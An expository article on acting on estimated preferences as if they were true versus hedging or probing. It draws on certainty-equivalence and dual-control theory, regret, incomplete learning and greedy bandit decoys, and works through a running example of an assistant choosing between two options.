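# Acting on estimated preferences as if they were true, or hedging while learning them

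## What does it mean to treat an estimate of someone's preferences as true?

Anyone who acts on another person's behalf works from an estimate of what that person wants. A doctor choosing between treatments and a software assistant drafting a reply both have to act before the estimate is good. They can do whatever would be best if the estimate were exactly right, or they can let doubt about it change their choice by playing safe, trying something partly to see how the person reacts, or asking. Control engineers, economists and statisticians have compared these policies since the 1950s, mostly for unknowns that have nothing to do with preferences, such as how sharply demand falls when a price rises or how a ship responds to its rudder. Their results apply to preferences to the extent that a set of numbers can describe what a person wants and the person's reactions give noisy evidence of those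 numbers.

### The loop

All of this work uses the same loop. The assistant starts with an estimate of an unknown preference parameter, θ, which might be one number for how much the user values brevity or many thousands of numbers. The assistant takes an action that looks good under the current estimate, gets feedback from the user, and revises the estimate, which then shapes its next action.

Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, give the loop a simple mathematical form. In round t a decision maker picks a number x_t, which could be a price or a drug dose, and observes a response

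y_t = f(x_t, θ) + ε_t

where f is a function that the decision maker knows and ε_t is random noise with an average of zero. After each round the decision maker fits θ by least squares: the new estimate, θ̂, is the value that minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the responses so far and the responses that f predicts. The next action is ψ(θ̂), where ψ is the rule that turns any value of θ into the best action for someone who knew that value to be correct.

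Most of the trouble in this set-up arises because the action x_t is an input to f, so the decision maker's choices determine what data come in. A seller who never changes the price collects plenty of sales figures but learns very little about how demand responds to price.

A policy is a rule that turns everything seen so far into the next action. A certainty-equivalent policy estimates the unknown parameter and then acts as if the estimate were exactly true. Its action depends only on the estimate's value, so an estimate based on three ratings leads to the same action as an equal estimate based on three thousand. A hedging policy also takes into account how uncertain the estimate is, which can change the action for two reasons. Caution means changing an action because the parameter is uncertain, without aiming to learn more, as when a doctor starts a frail patient on half the usual dose.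 Probing means choosing an action partly for the information its outcome will give. Dual control means choosing actions for both their immediate result and their effect on later knowledge.

Taking uncertainty into account when choosing requires representing it, usually as a set of probabilities. The prior assigns a probability to each possible value of θ before any feedback arrives, and the posterior is the updated set of probabilities afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each value by the probability of the observed feedback given that value, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. The posterior from one round serves as the prior for the next.

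### An assistant with two options

Suppose an assistant repeatedly chooses between two options, A and B, for the same user. It knows from long experience that A is worth 0.5 to this user. B is new, and the assistant's prior gives a 0.4 probability that B is worth 0.8 and a 0.6 probability that it is worth 0.2. Each time the assistant picks B, the user says "like" with probability equal to B's value, and "dislike" otherwise.

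B's expected value is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. That is less than 0.5, so a certainty-equivalent assistant picks A. The user's reaction to A gives no information about B, so the estimate for B stays at 0.44 and the assistant picks A in every later round.

Regret is the standard measure of what an assistant loses by treating its estimate as true. It is the total shortfall against a policy that knew the true parameter from the start. If v* is the value of the best option and v_t is the value of the option picked in round t, then regret after T rounds is the sum of v* − v_t over those rounds. If B is worth 0.2, the assistant that sticks with A has no regret. If B is worth 0.8, it loses 0.3 in every round. The prior probability that B is worth 0.8 is 0.4, so the expected loss is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 a round, or 12 after a hundred rounds.

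The loss of 12 is an average, because six users in ten lose nothing and the other four lose 30 each. Some theorems about regret bound the average loss over the prior (0.12 here), and others bound the loss for each possible truth separately (0.3 here). The distinction matters when someone claims that a policy's losses are small.

The assistant's first choice was reasonable, because A is the better of the two options to commit to. Picking B in every round would have an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 a round, compared with 0.12 for A. The assistant incurs the 0.12 loss because it never finds out whether B is good. If it tries B once and the response is "like", Bayes' rule raises the probability that B is good from 0.4 to 0.32/0.44, about 0.73, and B's expected value to about 0.64, which is higher than A's. After a "dislike", the probability falls to about 0.14 and the expected value to about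 0.29. A single piece of feedback can therefore reverse the ranking. Trying B lowers the expected value of that round by 0.06, so whether the trial is worthwhile depends on how many rounds are left in which to use the answer.

### Which estimate, exactly?

Acting as if an estimate were true requires first choosing what to estimate. The example above used B's expected value. Another natural estimate is B's most probable value, which is 0.2. Both estimates favour A here, but they can lead to different choices. If B's good value were 1 instead of 0.8 and everything else stayed the same, the most probable value would still be 0.2, so an assistant that uses that estimate would pick A. The expected value would be 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, so an assistant that averages over the whole posterior would pick B.

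Even if the assistant acts on averages, its choice can depend on which quantity it averages. Van de Water and Willems (1981), in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, raise this objection to earlier definitions. They take an uncertain quantity a and define b as its square root. Describing the system with b instead of a doesn't change it, but the square of b's mean generally differs from the mean of a, so replacing the uncertain quantity by its mean gives two different "certain" systems. Similarly, if the assistant's software stored the square root of B's value, the average would be about 0.626, and squaring that gives 0.392 instead of 0.44. With A worth 0.42, software that averages B's value directly would choose B, while software that averages the square root would choose A from the same probabilities.

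Van de Water and Willems repair the definition by taking the action that someone with perfect information would choose now in each possible state of the world, then averaging those actions using the probabilities that the observations support. This removes the dependence on notation, but it works only for actions that can be averaged, such as rudder angles. There is no option halfway between A and B, so for choices of that kind one has to specify which quantity the estimate refers to. In the running example it is B's expected value, 0.44.

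There is a larger gap between plugging in a point estimate, even a good one, and maximising expected value under the whole posterior. When the payoff is a straight-line function of the unknown quantity, as in the running example, the mean is all that matters and the two procedures agree. When the payoff curves, they don't. Åström (1975), in *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*, compares them for a controller that has to push a drifting process back to its target without knowing how strongly the process responds to a push. In a stripped-down version of his problem, the deviation to cancel is 1, the estimated response to a push of size 1 is b̂, and the posterior variance of that response is p. The certainty-equivalent controller pushes by 1/b̂, which would cancel the deviation exactly if b̂ were right. The expected squared error of a push u, however, is

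(1 − b̂u)² + pu²

and the second term grows with the size of the push. The push that minimises the whole expression is b̂/(b̂² + p). With b̂ = 1 and p = 1, the certainty-equivalent push is 1 and has an expected squared error of 1, while the best push is one half, with an expected squared error of 0.5. As p shrinks towards zero the two pushes converge. Åström calls the controller that uses the full expression "cautious", and it is the clearest case of caution in the sense defined above: the uncertainty changes the action, and nothing in the calculation rewards learning.

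So an assistant could have a perfectly accurate posterior, maximise expected value under it in every round, and still never probe. In the running example it would always pick A, like the assistant that plugs in 0.44. To probe, it has to account for how its current action will affect its later beliefs.

Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2005), in *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*, measure what a central bank gains by planning for how its own policy will change its beliefs. The bank has two rival models of the economy. In the first, planned inflation lowers unemployment; in the second, only unexpected inflation does. The bank assigns probability α to the first model being right. One version of the bank sets inflation as though α will never change, updates α by Bayes' rule when new data arrive, and then plans again as though the new α were permanent. Cogley and colleagues describe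 this as learning without experimenting. The other version takes into account how the data generated by its own inflation policy will change α. The value of experimentation is the difference between what the two versions achieve, measured under the bank's own beliefs. It can't be negative, because a bank that is free to experiment can always copy the one that doesn't.

The bank that freezes α uses its whole belief, both models with their weights, rather than a point estimate. But like a certainty-equivalent policy, it plans as if it had nothing left to learn. Even a decision maker who looks far ahead can plan this way. Van de Water and Willems's certainty-equivalent controller minimises cost over the whole remaining horizon, while the controller in Keskin and Zeevi's account optimises only the immediate reward. Neither takes into account that an action may improve later estimates.

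### Names for the same contrast

Several fields met this problem separately and named it separately.

| Field | Following the estimate | Responding to uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | self-tuning control | dual control |
| Economics | anticipated utility, or passive learning | active experimentation |
| Bandit theory | greedy | exploring |
| Learning from human feedback | fitting a reward model, then optimising it | optimism or pessimism |

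The rows correspond only roughly. "Anticipated utility" is the economist David Kreps's term. Cogley and Sargent (2008), in *Anticipated Utility and Rational Expectations as Approximations of Bayesian Decision Making*, describe his decision makers as updating by Bayes' rule but ignoring, when they optimise, that they will update again. The bank with the frozen α is a decision maker of this kind, and it can be cautious. In bandit theory, which studies repeated choice among a fixed set of options with noisy rewards, "greedy" means picking the option with the highest average reward so far.

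Optimistic and pessimistic methods share a cell in the table's last row because both respond to uncertainty, but they push behaviour in opposite directions. A reward model is a function that scores options by how much a person is estimated to prefer them. Developers commonly fit one to people's judgements of which of two answers is better, then train a system to produce answers that score highly. An optimistic method scores a poorly understood option near the top of its plausible range, so the system tries it and can learn more about it. A pessimistic method scores the same option near the bottom, so the system avoids it.

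Engineers call any control that updates itself from data "adaptive", which can mislead newcomers who take the word to imply hedging. Certainty-equivalent controllers are the usual kind, and Campi and Kumar (1998), in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, call certainty equivalence a standard approach in adaptive control. The classic example is Åström's self-tuning regulator (*Self-Tuning Regulators*, 1975). At each step, it fits the parameters of a simple model to the data by least squares, then computes its control from the fitted values. Åström classes these regulators as both adaptive and "nondual". They worked well enough for industry to run them on paper machines and an ore crusher, and one steered a supertanker for more than a year. The assistant that always picks A is also adaptive in this sense, because it would immediately revise its estimate of B if it received any feedback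 about B.

### Where the two ideas come from

Certainty equivalence began as a theorem. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* trace the term to a 1956 paper by the economist Herbert Simon and add that Henri Theil, a Dutch econometrician, had published a similar result in 1954. In *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, Theil (1957) showed that, under certain conditions, the best first action for a policy maker planning over several periods is the one that would be best if every uncertain element equalled its mean. Feldbaum (1960), working in Moscow, introduced the rival idea of dual control in *Dual control theory. I*, which posed the problem of designing a statistically optimal controller that has to investigate a system while steering it. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Adaptive Control*, summarize the principle as "directing as well as investigating". Keskin and Zeevi credit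 the statistician Herbert Robbins with a similar idea in 1952, when he proposed that someone choosing among uncertain options should schedule deliberate experiments. By the 1970s engineers used "certainty equivalence" to mean substituting estimates for true values, even in problems where Theil's conditions fail and the substitution is only a convenient approximation. Van de Water and Willems distinguish this sense from the original by saying that any problem that meets some technical requirements has a certainty-equivalent control law, but has the certainty equivalence property only if that law is also optimal.

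## When does acting on the estimate lose nothing?

Acting on the estimate loses nothing when the best action depends on the unknown quantity only through its mean. Simon and Theil proved that this happens in planning problems with three features, which *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) lists as a linear model, a quadratic loss and additive disturbances. In a linear model, the next state of the system is a weighted sum of its present state and the action. A quadratic loss grows with the square of the distance from the target. Additive disturbances are random shocks that add to the outcome and whose size doesn't depend on the action.

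### Why only the mean matters

Suppose a system sits at distance x from its target. The controller pushes it by u, a random shock v with mean m also moves it, and it ends up at x + u + v. The loss is the square of that final distance plus a charge of ru² for pushing. If we split the shock into its mean and its surprise, v = m + (v − m), and multiply out the square, the cross term averages to zero because the surprise does. The expected loss is

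(x + u + m)² + ru² + Var(v)

The controller can't affect the variance of the shock, so the best push is the one that would be best if the shock were certain to equal m. With several periods, the controller works backwards from the last one. The smallest loss it can achieve from any state is again a quadratic function of that state plus a constant, so the same argument applies one period earlier.

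*Certainty equivalence*, a lecture from the economics teaching site QuantEcon, checks this numerically for a system that keeps 90 per cent of its deviation from one period to the next. As the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0 to 3, the best push stays at about 0.52 times the current deviation, in the opposite direction. By the lecture's formula, noise at the top of that range adds about 250 to the expected discounted cost, but the controller can't reduce that addition by acting differently.

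The theorem even covers some forms of hedging. Hansen and Sargent, in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, study a decision maker who wants a rule that still works if the model is somewhat wrong. The decision maker still optimises as if the future were known and then inserts forecasts, adjusting only the forecasts to allow for error in the model.

The result fails when the unknown multiplies the action, as it did for Åström's cautious controller, whose expected loss contained the term pu². With several uncertain multipliers, even the direction of the correction is hard to predict. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* cites the economist Rudebusch's conclusion that almost nothing can be said in general about how the best rule changes, and notes that more uncertainty is sure to mean more caution only when the parameters are uncorrelated. *The Adaptive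 LQ Regulator* (2019) considers a controller that knows only that its linear system is one of several candidates, and shows that certainty equivalence holds only for sets of candidates that satisfy a special condition.

### The version for preferences

Squared loss isn't the only case that works. The mean is enough whenever the payoff from action a has the form

f(a) + g(a)θ + h(θ)

because averaging over θ replaces it by its mean in the middle term, and the last term is the same for every action. Squared loss fits this form, since (a − θ)² = a² − 2aθ + θ².

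Many models of preference are also linear in their unknown weights. Suppose a user values a reply for its brevity and its detail, with unknown weights w₁ and w₂. If reply a has brevity φ₁(a) and detail φ₂(a), its value is w₁φ₁(a) + w₂φ₂(a), and its expected value is E[w₁]φ₁(a) + E[w₂]φ₂(a). The best reply is therefore the one that would be best for a user whose weights equalled the posterior means. The same holds for a plan with many steps if the assistant knows what its actions lead to, because each plan then has a known expected total of brevity and of detail, and its value is a weighted sum of those totals.

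*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proves this step for general reward functions and builds a learning method on it. The method infers what someone wants from their behaviour, and under the proof's assumptions, the inferred rewards converge to the posterior mean as training data grow. In one test, the method inferred rewards for a pick-and-place task from simulated robot arms that reached towards a goal without picking anything up. Policies trained on the inferred rewards covered about 82 per cent of the distance to the goal, against 90 per cent for policies trained on the true rewards. However, the inferred rewards sometimes had false peaks in regions that the training data missed but a policy might explore, so how well acting on the estimated mean works depends on how accurate the estimate is where the policy goes.

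The assistant has to know the consequences of its actions because payoffs usually aren't linear in the probabilities that determine them. *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* (2024) gives the example of a gambler who can keep playing or leave a casino, and whose chance of winning is one of two equally likely values. Never playing is worth 1 on average and always playing is worth −45.55, but the best fixed policy plays with a probability between 0 and 1 and is worth about 1.34. A gambler who knew the odds could do at least as well by always playing or always leaving as by mixing the two, so planning for a single estimate of the odds gives no reason to mix.

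The assistant's actions also mustn't affect what it learns. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) explains that planning for changes in one's own beliefs takes a lot of computation because the set of possible beliefs is often infinite. A common shortcut, which *EUBRL* (2025) calls the mean MDP, averages the rewards and the chances of each outcome under today's belief, then plans as if that belief won't change, like the central bank that learns without experimenting. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model of step-by-step choice in which the present state and action determine the chances of what happens next. When the preference weights are unknown but the consequences of actions are known, the averaging is exact, so the only possible loss comes from treating the belief as fixed.

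Freezing the belief can lose value even when news arrives regardless of what the assistant does. Suppose the assistant has to book option A or B from the running example, and the user will reveal B's value tomorrow. A non-refundable booking of A is worth 0.5. A flexible booking lets the assistant choose tomorrow but reduces the value of either option by 0.02. If the assistant treats B's mean of 0.44 as its true value, it expects to choose A tomorrow, so it values the flexible booking at 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48 and takes the non-refundable one. But the flexible booking's expected value is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.60. When news is on the way, the posterior-mean result therefore also requires that today's action leave tomorrow's options unchanged.

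The Simon–Theil problem avoids this difficulty because the controller can push by any amount from any state, so later information is equally valuable in every state. Limits on the push can bring the difficulty back. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) shows that certainty equivalence is still optimal under such limits when one step remains, but for longer horizons it shows this only for part of the state space.

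A single round of the running example meets every condition. A is worth 0.5 and B's mean is 0.44, so A is better by 0.06 in expectation. The gap would be the same if B were certain to be worth 0.44, or if B had a 0.44 chance of being worth 1 and were otherwise worthless. Over many rounds, following the mean would still be optimal if the user commented on B in every round, whichever option the assistant picked. The assistant would pick A in the first round and switch to B in the second if the first comment was a "like". Its expected value in the second round would be 0.44 × 0.64 + 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.56, and it would lose nothing in the first. In the original example, the user comments only on the chosen option, so an assistant that follows the mean keeps picking A and never learns more about B.

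### When actions don't affect future uncertainty

Control theorists have a precise version of the condition that actions mustn't affect learning. *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (Derpich and Yüksel, 2022) traces it to a 1974 theorem by Bar-Shalom and Tse. The theorem concerns a linear system with a quadratic cost and a sensor that can distort the state in any way. A control has no dual effect of second order if the variance of the estimation error, given everything observed so far, doesn't depend on past controls. Bar-Shalom and Tse claimed that the certainty-equivalent policy is optimal for every choice of cost weights if and only if this condition holds.

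A sensor that reports the state plus Gaussian noise satisfies the condition when the shocks are also Gaussian. The controller can subtract the known effect of its push from the reading, and what remains is equally noisy after any push. A sensor that reports only whether the state is positive or negative doesn't satisfy the condition, because a hard push in the positive direction makes a reading of "positive" almost certain in advance.

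Derpich and Yüksel found an error in half the proof and used this kind of sensor to show that half the theorem is false. Their system starts at an unknown position with a mean of zero. The first reading is blank and the second gives only the sign. Since the estimated position is zero, the certainty-equivalent controller doesn't push at first. This happens to make the coming sign as informative as possible, because positive and negative are equally likely. If the position carries over fully and its starting variance and the variance of the shock are both 1, the variance before the sign arrives is 2. The sign cuts it to about 0.73 if the controller doesn't push, but leaves it close to 2 after a very hard push. The certainty-equivalent policy is optimal here even though actions affect learning.

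Something similar can happen with preferences. Suppose a user's ideal amount of something is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the loss is the squared error, and the user truthfully replies "too much" or "too little" each time. Choosing the mean, 0.5, minimises the immediate loss. It also halves the remaining range, which is the best split for reducing later losses, and the midpoint does both in every later round too. This agreement depends on the symmetry of the problem. In Derpich and Yüksel's system, if the starting estimate weren't zero, the certainty-equivalent push would depend on how heavily pushing is penalised, but the most informative push wouldn't.

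They also replace the 1974 condition with a weaker one that still guarantees certainty equivalence. The average squared estimation error has to be the same for every policy in some set that contains the optimal policy and the certainty-equivalent one. In their example, a sensor is exact while the state stays within a certain range and noisy beyond it. The certainty-equivalent controller keeps the state in that range, so its estimates are always exact. The example violates the original condition because a hard enough push would move the state out of range and make the estimates less accurate, but no good controller would push that hard. For an assistant, this means that feedback has to be equally informative across the actions it might sensibly take, rather than across every possible action.

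### How large is the loss when the conditions fail?

Malinvaud's *First Order Certainty Equivalence* (1969) showed that the theorem still holds approximately when the payoffs aren't quadratic and the relations aren't linear, provided the functions are differentiable. The loss from ignoring uncertainty can shrink quickly as the uncertainty falls. In Åström's controller, with an estimated response of 1 and a variance of p, ignoring the uncertainty raises the expected loss by p²/(1 + p), which is 0.5 when p is 1 but only about 0.0001 when p is 0.01.

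*Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) bounds the loss over a whole sequence of decisions when the controller can't fully observe the system. The certainty-equivalent controller takes the rule that would be best if it could see the true state and applies it to an estimate. The bound requires that similar states have similar costs and lead to similar next states. It also depends on η_t, the expected distance between the true state and the estimate after the worst possible history up to step t. The bound is twice the sum of the possible errors in the immediate cost and the next state over the remaining steps, with each next-state error weighted by how steeply future costs vary. If every observation lies within r of the true state, the bound is 2rL, where L depends on the smoothness of the problem and the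 number of steps, so halving r halves the bound.

Bozkurt and colleagues extend this to unknown parameters, which could include preferences, by treating them as a hidden part of the state. If η_t falls fast enough, for example exponentially, the bound stays finite however long the process runs. But the theorem assumes that η_t falls, and η_t is a worst case over all histories, including those in which the controller learned nothing. In the running example, an assistant that has only ever picked A still has an expected error of 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.288 about B. The bound is therefore at least 0.576 a round, although the true expected loss can't exceed 0.12. This makes the bound useful mainly when the estimates are already good.

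Bozkurt and colleagues also point out that a certainty-equivalent policy will never give up any payoff for a measurement that reveals the true state, because it treats its estimate as error-free. Such an assistant would never give up any payoff to ask the user about B. Yet in a single round, knowing B's value would raise the expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.62, so asking would be worthwhile if it reduced the payoff by less than 0.12.

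### Losses that are worse on one side

Acting on the mean can lose value even in a single decision with nothing to learn. Suppose again that a user's ideal amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, but overshooting it now costs 3 per unit and undershooting costs 1. The expected loss from choosing a is

3a²/2 + (1 − a)²/2

Raising the amount a slightly adds 3 per unit to the loss if a is already too high, which has probability a, and reduces it by 1 per unit if a is too low, which has probability 1 − a. The expected increase and reduction balance when 3a = 1 − a, so the best choice is 0.25, with an expected loss of 0.375. Acting on the mean, 0.5, gives an expected loss of 0.5, a third more.

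Better estimates help less here than in Åström's problem. If the range of possible amounts shrinks to a tenth of its width, the extra loss from using the mean falls only to a tenth, from 0.125 to 0.0125. In Åström's problem, reducing the standard deviation tenfold cut the extra loss from 0.5 to about 0.0001. The difference arises because the slope of the loss jumps at the ideal amount here, so the loss doesn't meet Malinvaud's requirement of differentiability.

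When the loss is an ordinary distance between the action and the unknown, acting on the mean has an expected loss of at most three times the optimum. The control-theory notes *Certainty equivalence* attribute this limit to Hans Witsenhausen and give an example that comes close to it. The unknown is −1 with probability 0.99 and 99 with probability 0.01, and the only actions are −1 and +1. The mean is 0, so the two actions look equally good, but −1 has an expected loss of 1 and +1 has an expected loss of 2.96. The limit doesn't cover the three-to-one loss above, since an ordinary distance is the same in both directions.

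Acting on the estimate can therefore lose value for two reasons. First, the value may not be linear in the unknown, as with lopsided losses or a flexible booking. The assistant can correct for this by averaging payoffs over the whole posterior and including the choices it will have after it learns more. Second, the assistant's actions may change what it learns, and averaging today's payoffs can't correct for that.

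## How can acting on the estimate stop the learning?

Some wrong estimates lead to actions whose results are just what those estimates predict. The results then provide no information that would correct the estimates, so the estimates stay wrong. This is usually called incomplete learning.

### An estimate that cuts off its own feedback

Suppose an assistant can add x units of detail to its standard reply, or remove some, in which case x is negative. Each unit is worth θ to the user and costs 1 in reading time, and any departure from the standard length costs a further x²/2. The net value is (θ − 1)x − x²/2, which is highest at x = θ − 1. After each reply the assistant sees a noisy rating of what the detail was worth:

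y_t = θx_t + ε_t

A certainty-equivalent assistant estimates θ by least squares and sets x to θ̂ − 1. These are the equations of Keskin and Zeevi's main example, though the story about replies isn't theirs. The estimate works out as

θ̂ = Σx_s y_s / Σx_s² = θ + Σx_s ε_s / Σx_s²

If θ̂ equals 1, the assistant adds no detail, because by its estimate the benefit of detail exactly offsets the drawback. The next rating is then only noise, and the round adds nothing to either sum, so the estimate stays at 1 forever. If θ is really 2.5, the assistant gives up 1.5²/2 = 1.125 in every round.

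The estimate has no chance of equaling exactly 1, so its behaviour near 1 matters. The sum of squared controls, J = Σx_s², measures how much information the assistant has accumulated. The error in θ̂ is typically about σ/√J, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Keskin and Zeevi prove that, in the long run, θ̂ converges either to the true θ or to 1. It converges to the true θ if J grows without limit, because the noise averages out. If J stays finite, the controls must shrink towards zero, which means that θ̂ converges to 1.

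Their Theorem 1 establishes that the bad outcome has a positive probability for every true value other than 1 itself. They describe the cause as a vicious cycle, in which a control near zero produces weak signals, and weak signals leave the estimate near 1. Rewriting the update makes the pull visible. If e_t is the gap between the rating and the assistant's prediction of it, the next control is

x_{t+1} = x_t(1 + e_t/J_t)

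The true θ affects e only through the term (θ − θ̂)x, which vanishes as x approaches zero. When x is close to zero, e is therefore almost all noise, and each round multiplies the control by a random factor that averages about 1. Repeated multiplication of this kind tends to shrink a number. For example, a 30 per cent rise followed by a 30 per cent fall leaves 91 per cent of the original. Moves of that size are typical when J = 10 and σ = 3. When J is much smaller than σ, a single shock can still move the estimate far from 1.

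Keskin and Zeevi simulated this 2,000 times with θ = 2.5, σ = 3 and a first control of 1. After 10,000 rounds, the estimate had settled at 1 in about 20 per cent of the runs, and the same 20 per cent were still at 1 after 30,000. In a variant with a curved response and σ = 6, the share was 30 per cent. These figures depend heavily on how a run starts. The first estimate is based on a single rating with a standard deviation of 3, so it has about a 12 per cent chance of falling within half a unit of 1.

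The assistant can fall into this trap only if its estimate can take the uninformative value. If it knows in advance that θ is at least 1.5 and never lets its estimate fall below that, the control never drops below 0.5, J grows without limit, and the estimate converges to the truth with probability one. The danger is therefore with features that an assistant might reasonably leave out altogether. *Exploration-exploitation trade-off for continuous-time episodic reinforcement learning with linear-convex models* (Szpruch, Treetanthiploet and Zhang, 2021) gives an example that requires no bad luck. A controller has two levers, and its best use of each is proportional to that lever's estimated effect. If it starts with an estimate of zero for the second lever, it never pulls that lever and never learns what the lever does.

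Changes in the user's tastes, θ, don't help much in escaping the trap, because they reach the assistant only through the product θx, which is close to zero whatever θ is. When Keskin and Zeevi let θ drift slowly up and down between 2.5 and 4.5, about 20 per cent of runs still ended at 1. When θ followed a random walk, which kept bringing it back towards 1, the share rose to about 45 per cent. Only a θ that kept moving away from 1 made a large difference. When it rose slowly without limit, the estimates followed it in more than 96 per cent of runs.

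### Escaping by limiting memory

Keskin and Zeevi also propose a remedy that keeps the rule x = θ̂ − 1 and changes how the assistant estimates θ. The assistant holds its control fixed at some value X for a window of w rounds, estimates θ from that window alone, and uses the new estimate to set the control for the next window. The length of the window depends on the control:

w ≥ ν log(τ + w) / X²

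Here τ is the number of rounds before the window starts and ν is a constant. A control close to zero gives little information per round, so the assistant keeps it longer. By the end of the window, wX² is at least ν log(τ + w), however small X was. The standard deviation of the new estimate is σ/√(wX²), so an uninformative control no longer leads to a poor estimate. The assistant also discards the earlier data, so an unlucky start can't keep the estimate near its old value.

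With this change, the probability of converging to 1 is zero, and the estimate eventually stays within any chosen margin of error with high probability. In simulations of the θ = 2.5 case, more than 95 per cent of runs had an estimate within 5 per cent of the true value after 10,000 rounds. The change doesn't involve forced exploration, meaning scheduled departures from the action based on the estimate.

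The comparison with the original policy is confounded, however, because the two policies started with different amounts of data. The limited-memory runs began with 200 rounds at a control of 1, after which the estimate has a standard deviation of 3/√200, or about 0.21, so a value of 1 is seven standard deviations below the true value. The original policy started with a single rating, and it would probably have avoided the trap too if it had started with 200. The guarantee against getting stuck also allows a very long wait. With ν = 250, as in the simulations, an assistant whose control had fallen to 0.1 would have to keep it there for more than 300,000 rounds.

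### From a conjecture to buyers' preferences

Early evidence suggested that certainty-equivalent control would find the right action by itself. Taylor and Anderson (1976), in *Some Experimental Results on the Statistical Properties of Least Squares Estimates*, simulated a linear model with two unknown parameters. The control appeared to converge to its correct value, with no more long-run variation than under any other rule that converges. One combination of the two parameter estimates also converged, but if the individual estimates converged at all, their errors shrank only in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of rounds. At that rate, the error after 100 rounds would not halve until round 10,000.

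*Iterated least squares in multiperiod control* (Lai and Robbins, 1982) disproved the conjecture with a case in which the control has upper and lower limits and settles on one of them by mistake. This could happen if raising the control raises the outcome, but one unluckily high reading at a low control makes the relation look negative. A controller meant to lower the outcome then raises the control until it hits the upper limit. All later readings come from that limit. They give an accurate estimate of the outcome there, but the estimated slope still depends on comparing that outcome with the misleading early reading.

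Learning can also stop without the limits in that example. Keskin and Zeevi's model has none, and its trap lies in the middle of the range. They also cite work by Borkar and Varaiya from 1979 and 1982 on Markov chains, which are processes that move between states at random. In these problems, the probability of each move depends on the action and an unknown parameter, and adaptive rules can fail to identify that parameter. The estimate can stay at a wrong value if that value gives the right probabilities under the actions it leads the rule to choose.

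In pricing, the unknown is what people want, since a demand curve summarises how much buyers are willing to pay. Suppose expected sales at price p are 100 − 10p. The best price is 5, which brings in 250. A seller who charges 4 sells 60 on average and takes in 240. If that seller believes that sales follow 120 − 15p, they expect to sell 60 at a price of 4, and 4 is the best price under that belief. A seller who charges 8 sells 20 on average and takes in 160, but if they believe that sales follow 40 − 2.5p, they expect those sales and 8 looks like the best price. For every price between 0 and 10, there is a demand curve that matches average sales at that price and makes it look like the best one, but only the curve for a price of 5 is correct.

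den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, prove that a certainty-equivalent seller facing two unknown demand parameters may never learn the best price. Keskin and Zeevi simulated a problem of this type in which the best control was 1.1, and the controls settled at a variety of other values. With two unknowns, the price that leaves the estimates unchanged is the average of the prices charged so far, so the location of the trap depends on the seller's own history.

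den Boer and Zwart base their remedy on that average. The seller charges the certainty-equivalent price unless it falls inside a "taboo interval" around the average past price, in which case the seller has to choose a price outside the interval. The interval shrinks as data accumulate. Under this policy the seller eventually learns the best price, and regret after T periods grows no faster than T^(1/2+δ), where δ can be as small as one likes. A seller who is stuck at the wrong price has regret that grows in proportion to T.

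### Decoys

Each wrong demand curve above matches the true demand at the price it recommends, but that price isn't the best one. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, call such a belief a decoy. They prove that in any problem with finitely many options and candidate beliefs, the existence of a decoy determines whether greedy choice fails.

In their set-up, the decision maker has a list of candidate reward functions, each of which assigns an average reward to every option. The true function f* is on the list. After some warm-up data, the greedy policy repeatedly finds the candidate that best fits all the rewards so far by least squares, and picks the option that is best under it. A candidate f_dec is a decoy for f* if its best option, a_dec, satisfies

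f_dec(a_dec) = f*(a_dec) < f*(a*)

where a* is the truly best option. If the list contains no decoy for f*, the problem is "self-identifiable". This means that learning the exact average reward of any inferior option is enough to prove that the option is inferior.

The running example has two candidates, which differ only in whether B is worth 0.8 or 0.2. Suppose B is truly worth 0.8. Under the candidate in which B is worth 0.2, the best option is A, with a predicted value of 0.5. That prediction is correct, but A is worth less than B. This candidate is therefore a decoy, and A is its decoy option.

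If B is truly worth 0.2, there is no decoy, because B is the only inferior option and anyone who learns its value knows that A is better. So an assistant with the same list of candidates is safe with one user and at risk with another, and it can't tell in advance which user it has.

Extra knowledge can remove the decoy. If the assistant knew that the values of A and B always add up to 1.3, it could work out that B is worth 0.8 once it discovered that A is worth 0.5. Extra feedback can also remove it. Slivkins and colleagues extend their theorem to problems in which the decision maker observes more than the reward. In those problems, a decoy has to match everything the decision maker would observe. If the user commented on B in every round, the candidate with B at 0.2 would predict the wrong comments and would no longer be a decoy.

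Their Theorem 3 has a half for each case. Both use the function gap, Γ(f), which is the smallest non-zero difference between f and any other candidate on any option. Let K be the number of options and T₀ the number of warm-up rounds. If the problem is self-identifiable, expected regret after t rounds is at most

T₀ + (K/Γ(f*))² · O(log t)

where O(log t) stands for log t times an unstated constant. The proof uses the fact that picking an inferior option reveals its value. After enough picks, the data rule out every candidate that gets that value wrong, and all the remaining candidates rank the option as inferior, so the greedy policy drops it. In the running example with B worth 0.2, K is 2 and Γ is 0.6, so the factor in front of the logarithm is about 11 times the unstated constant.

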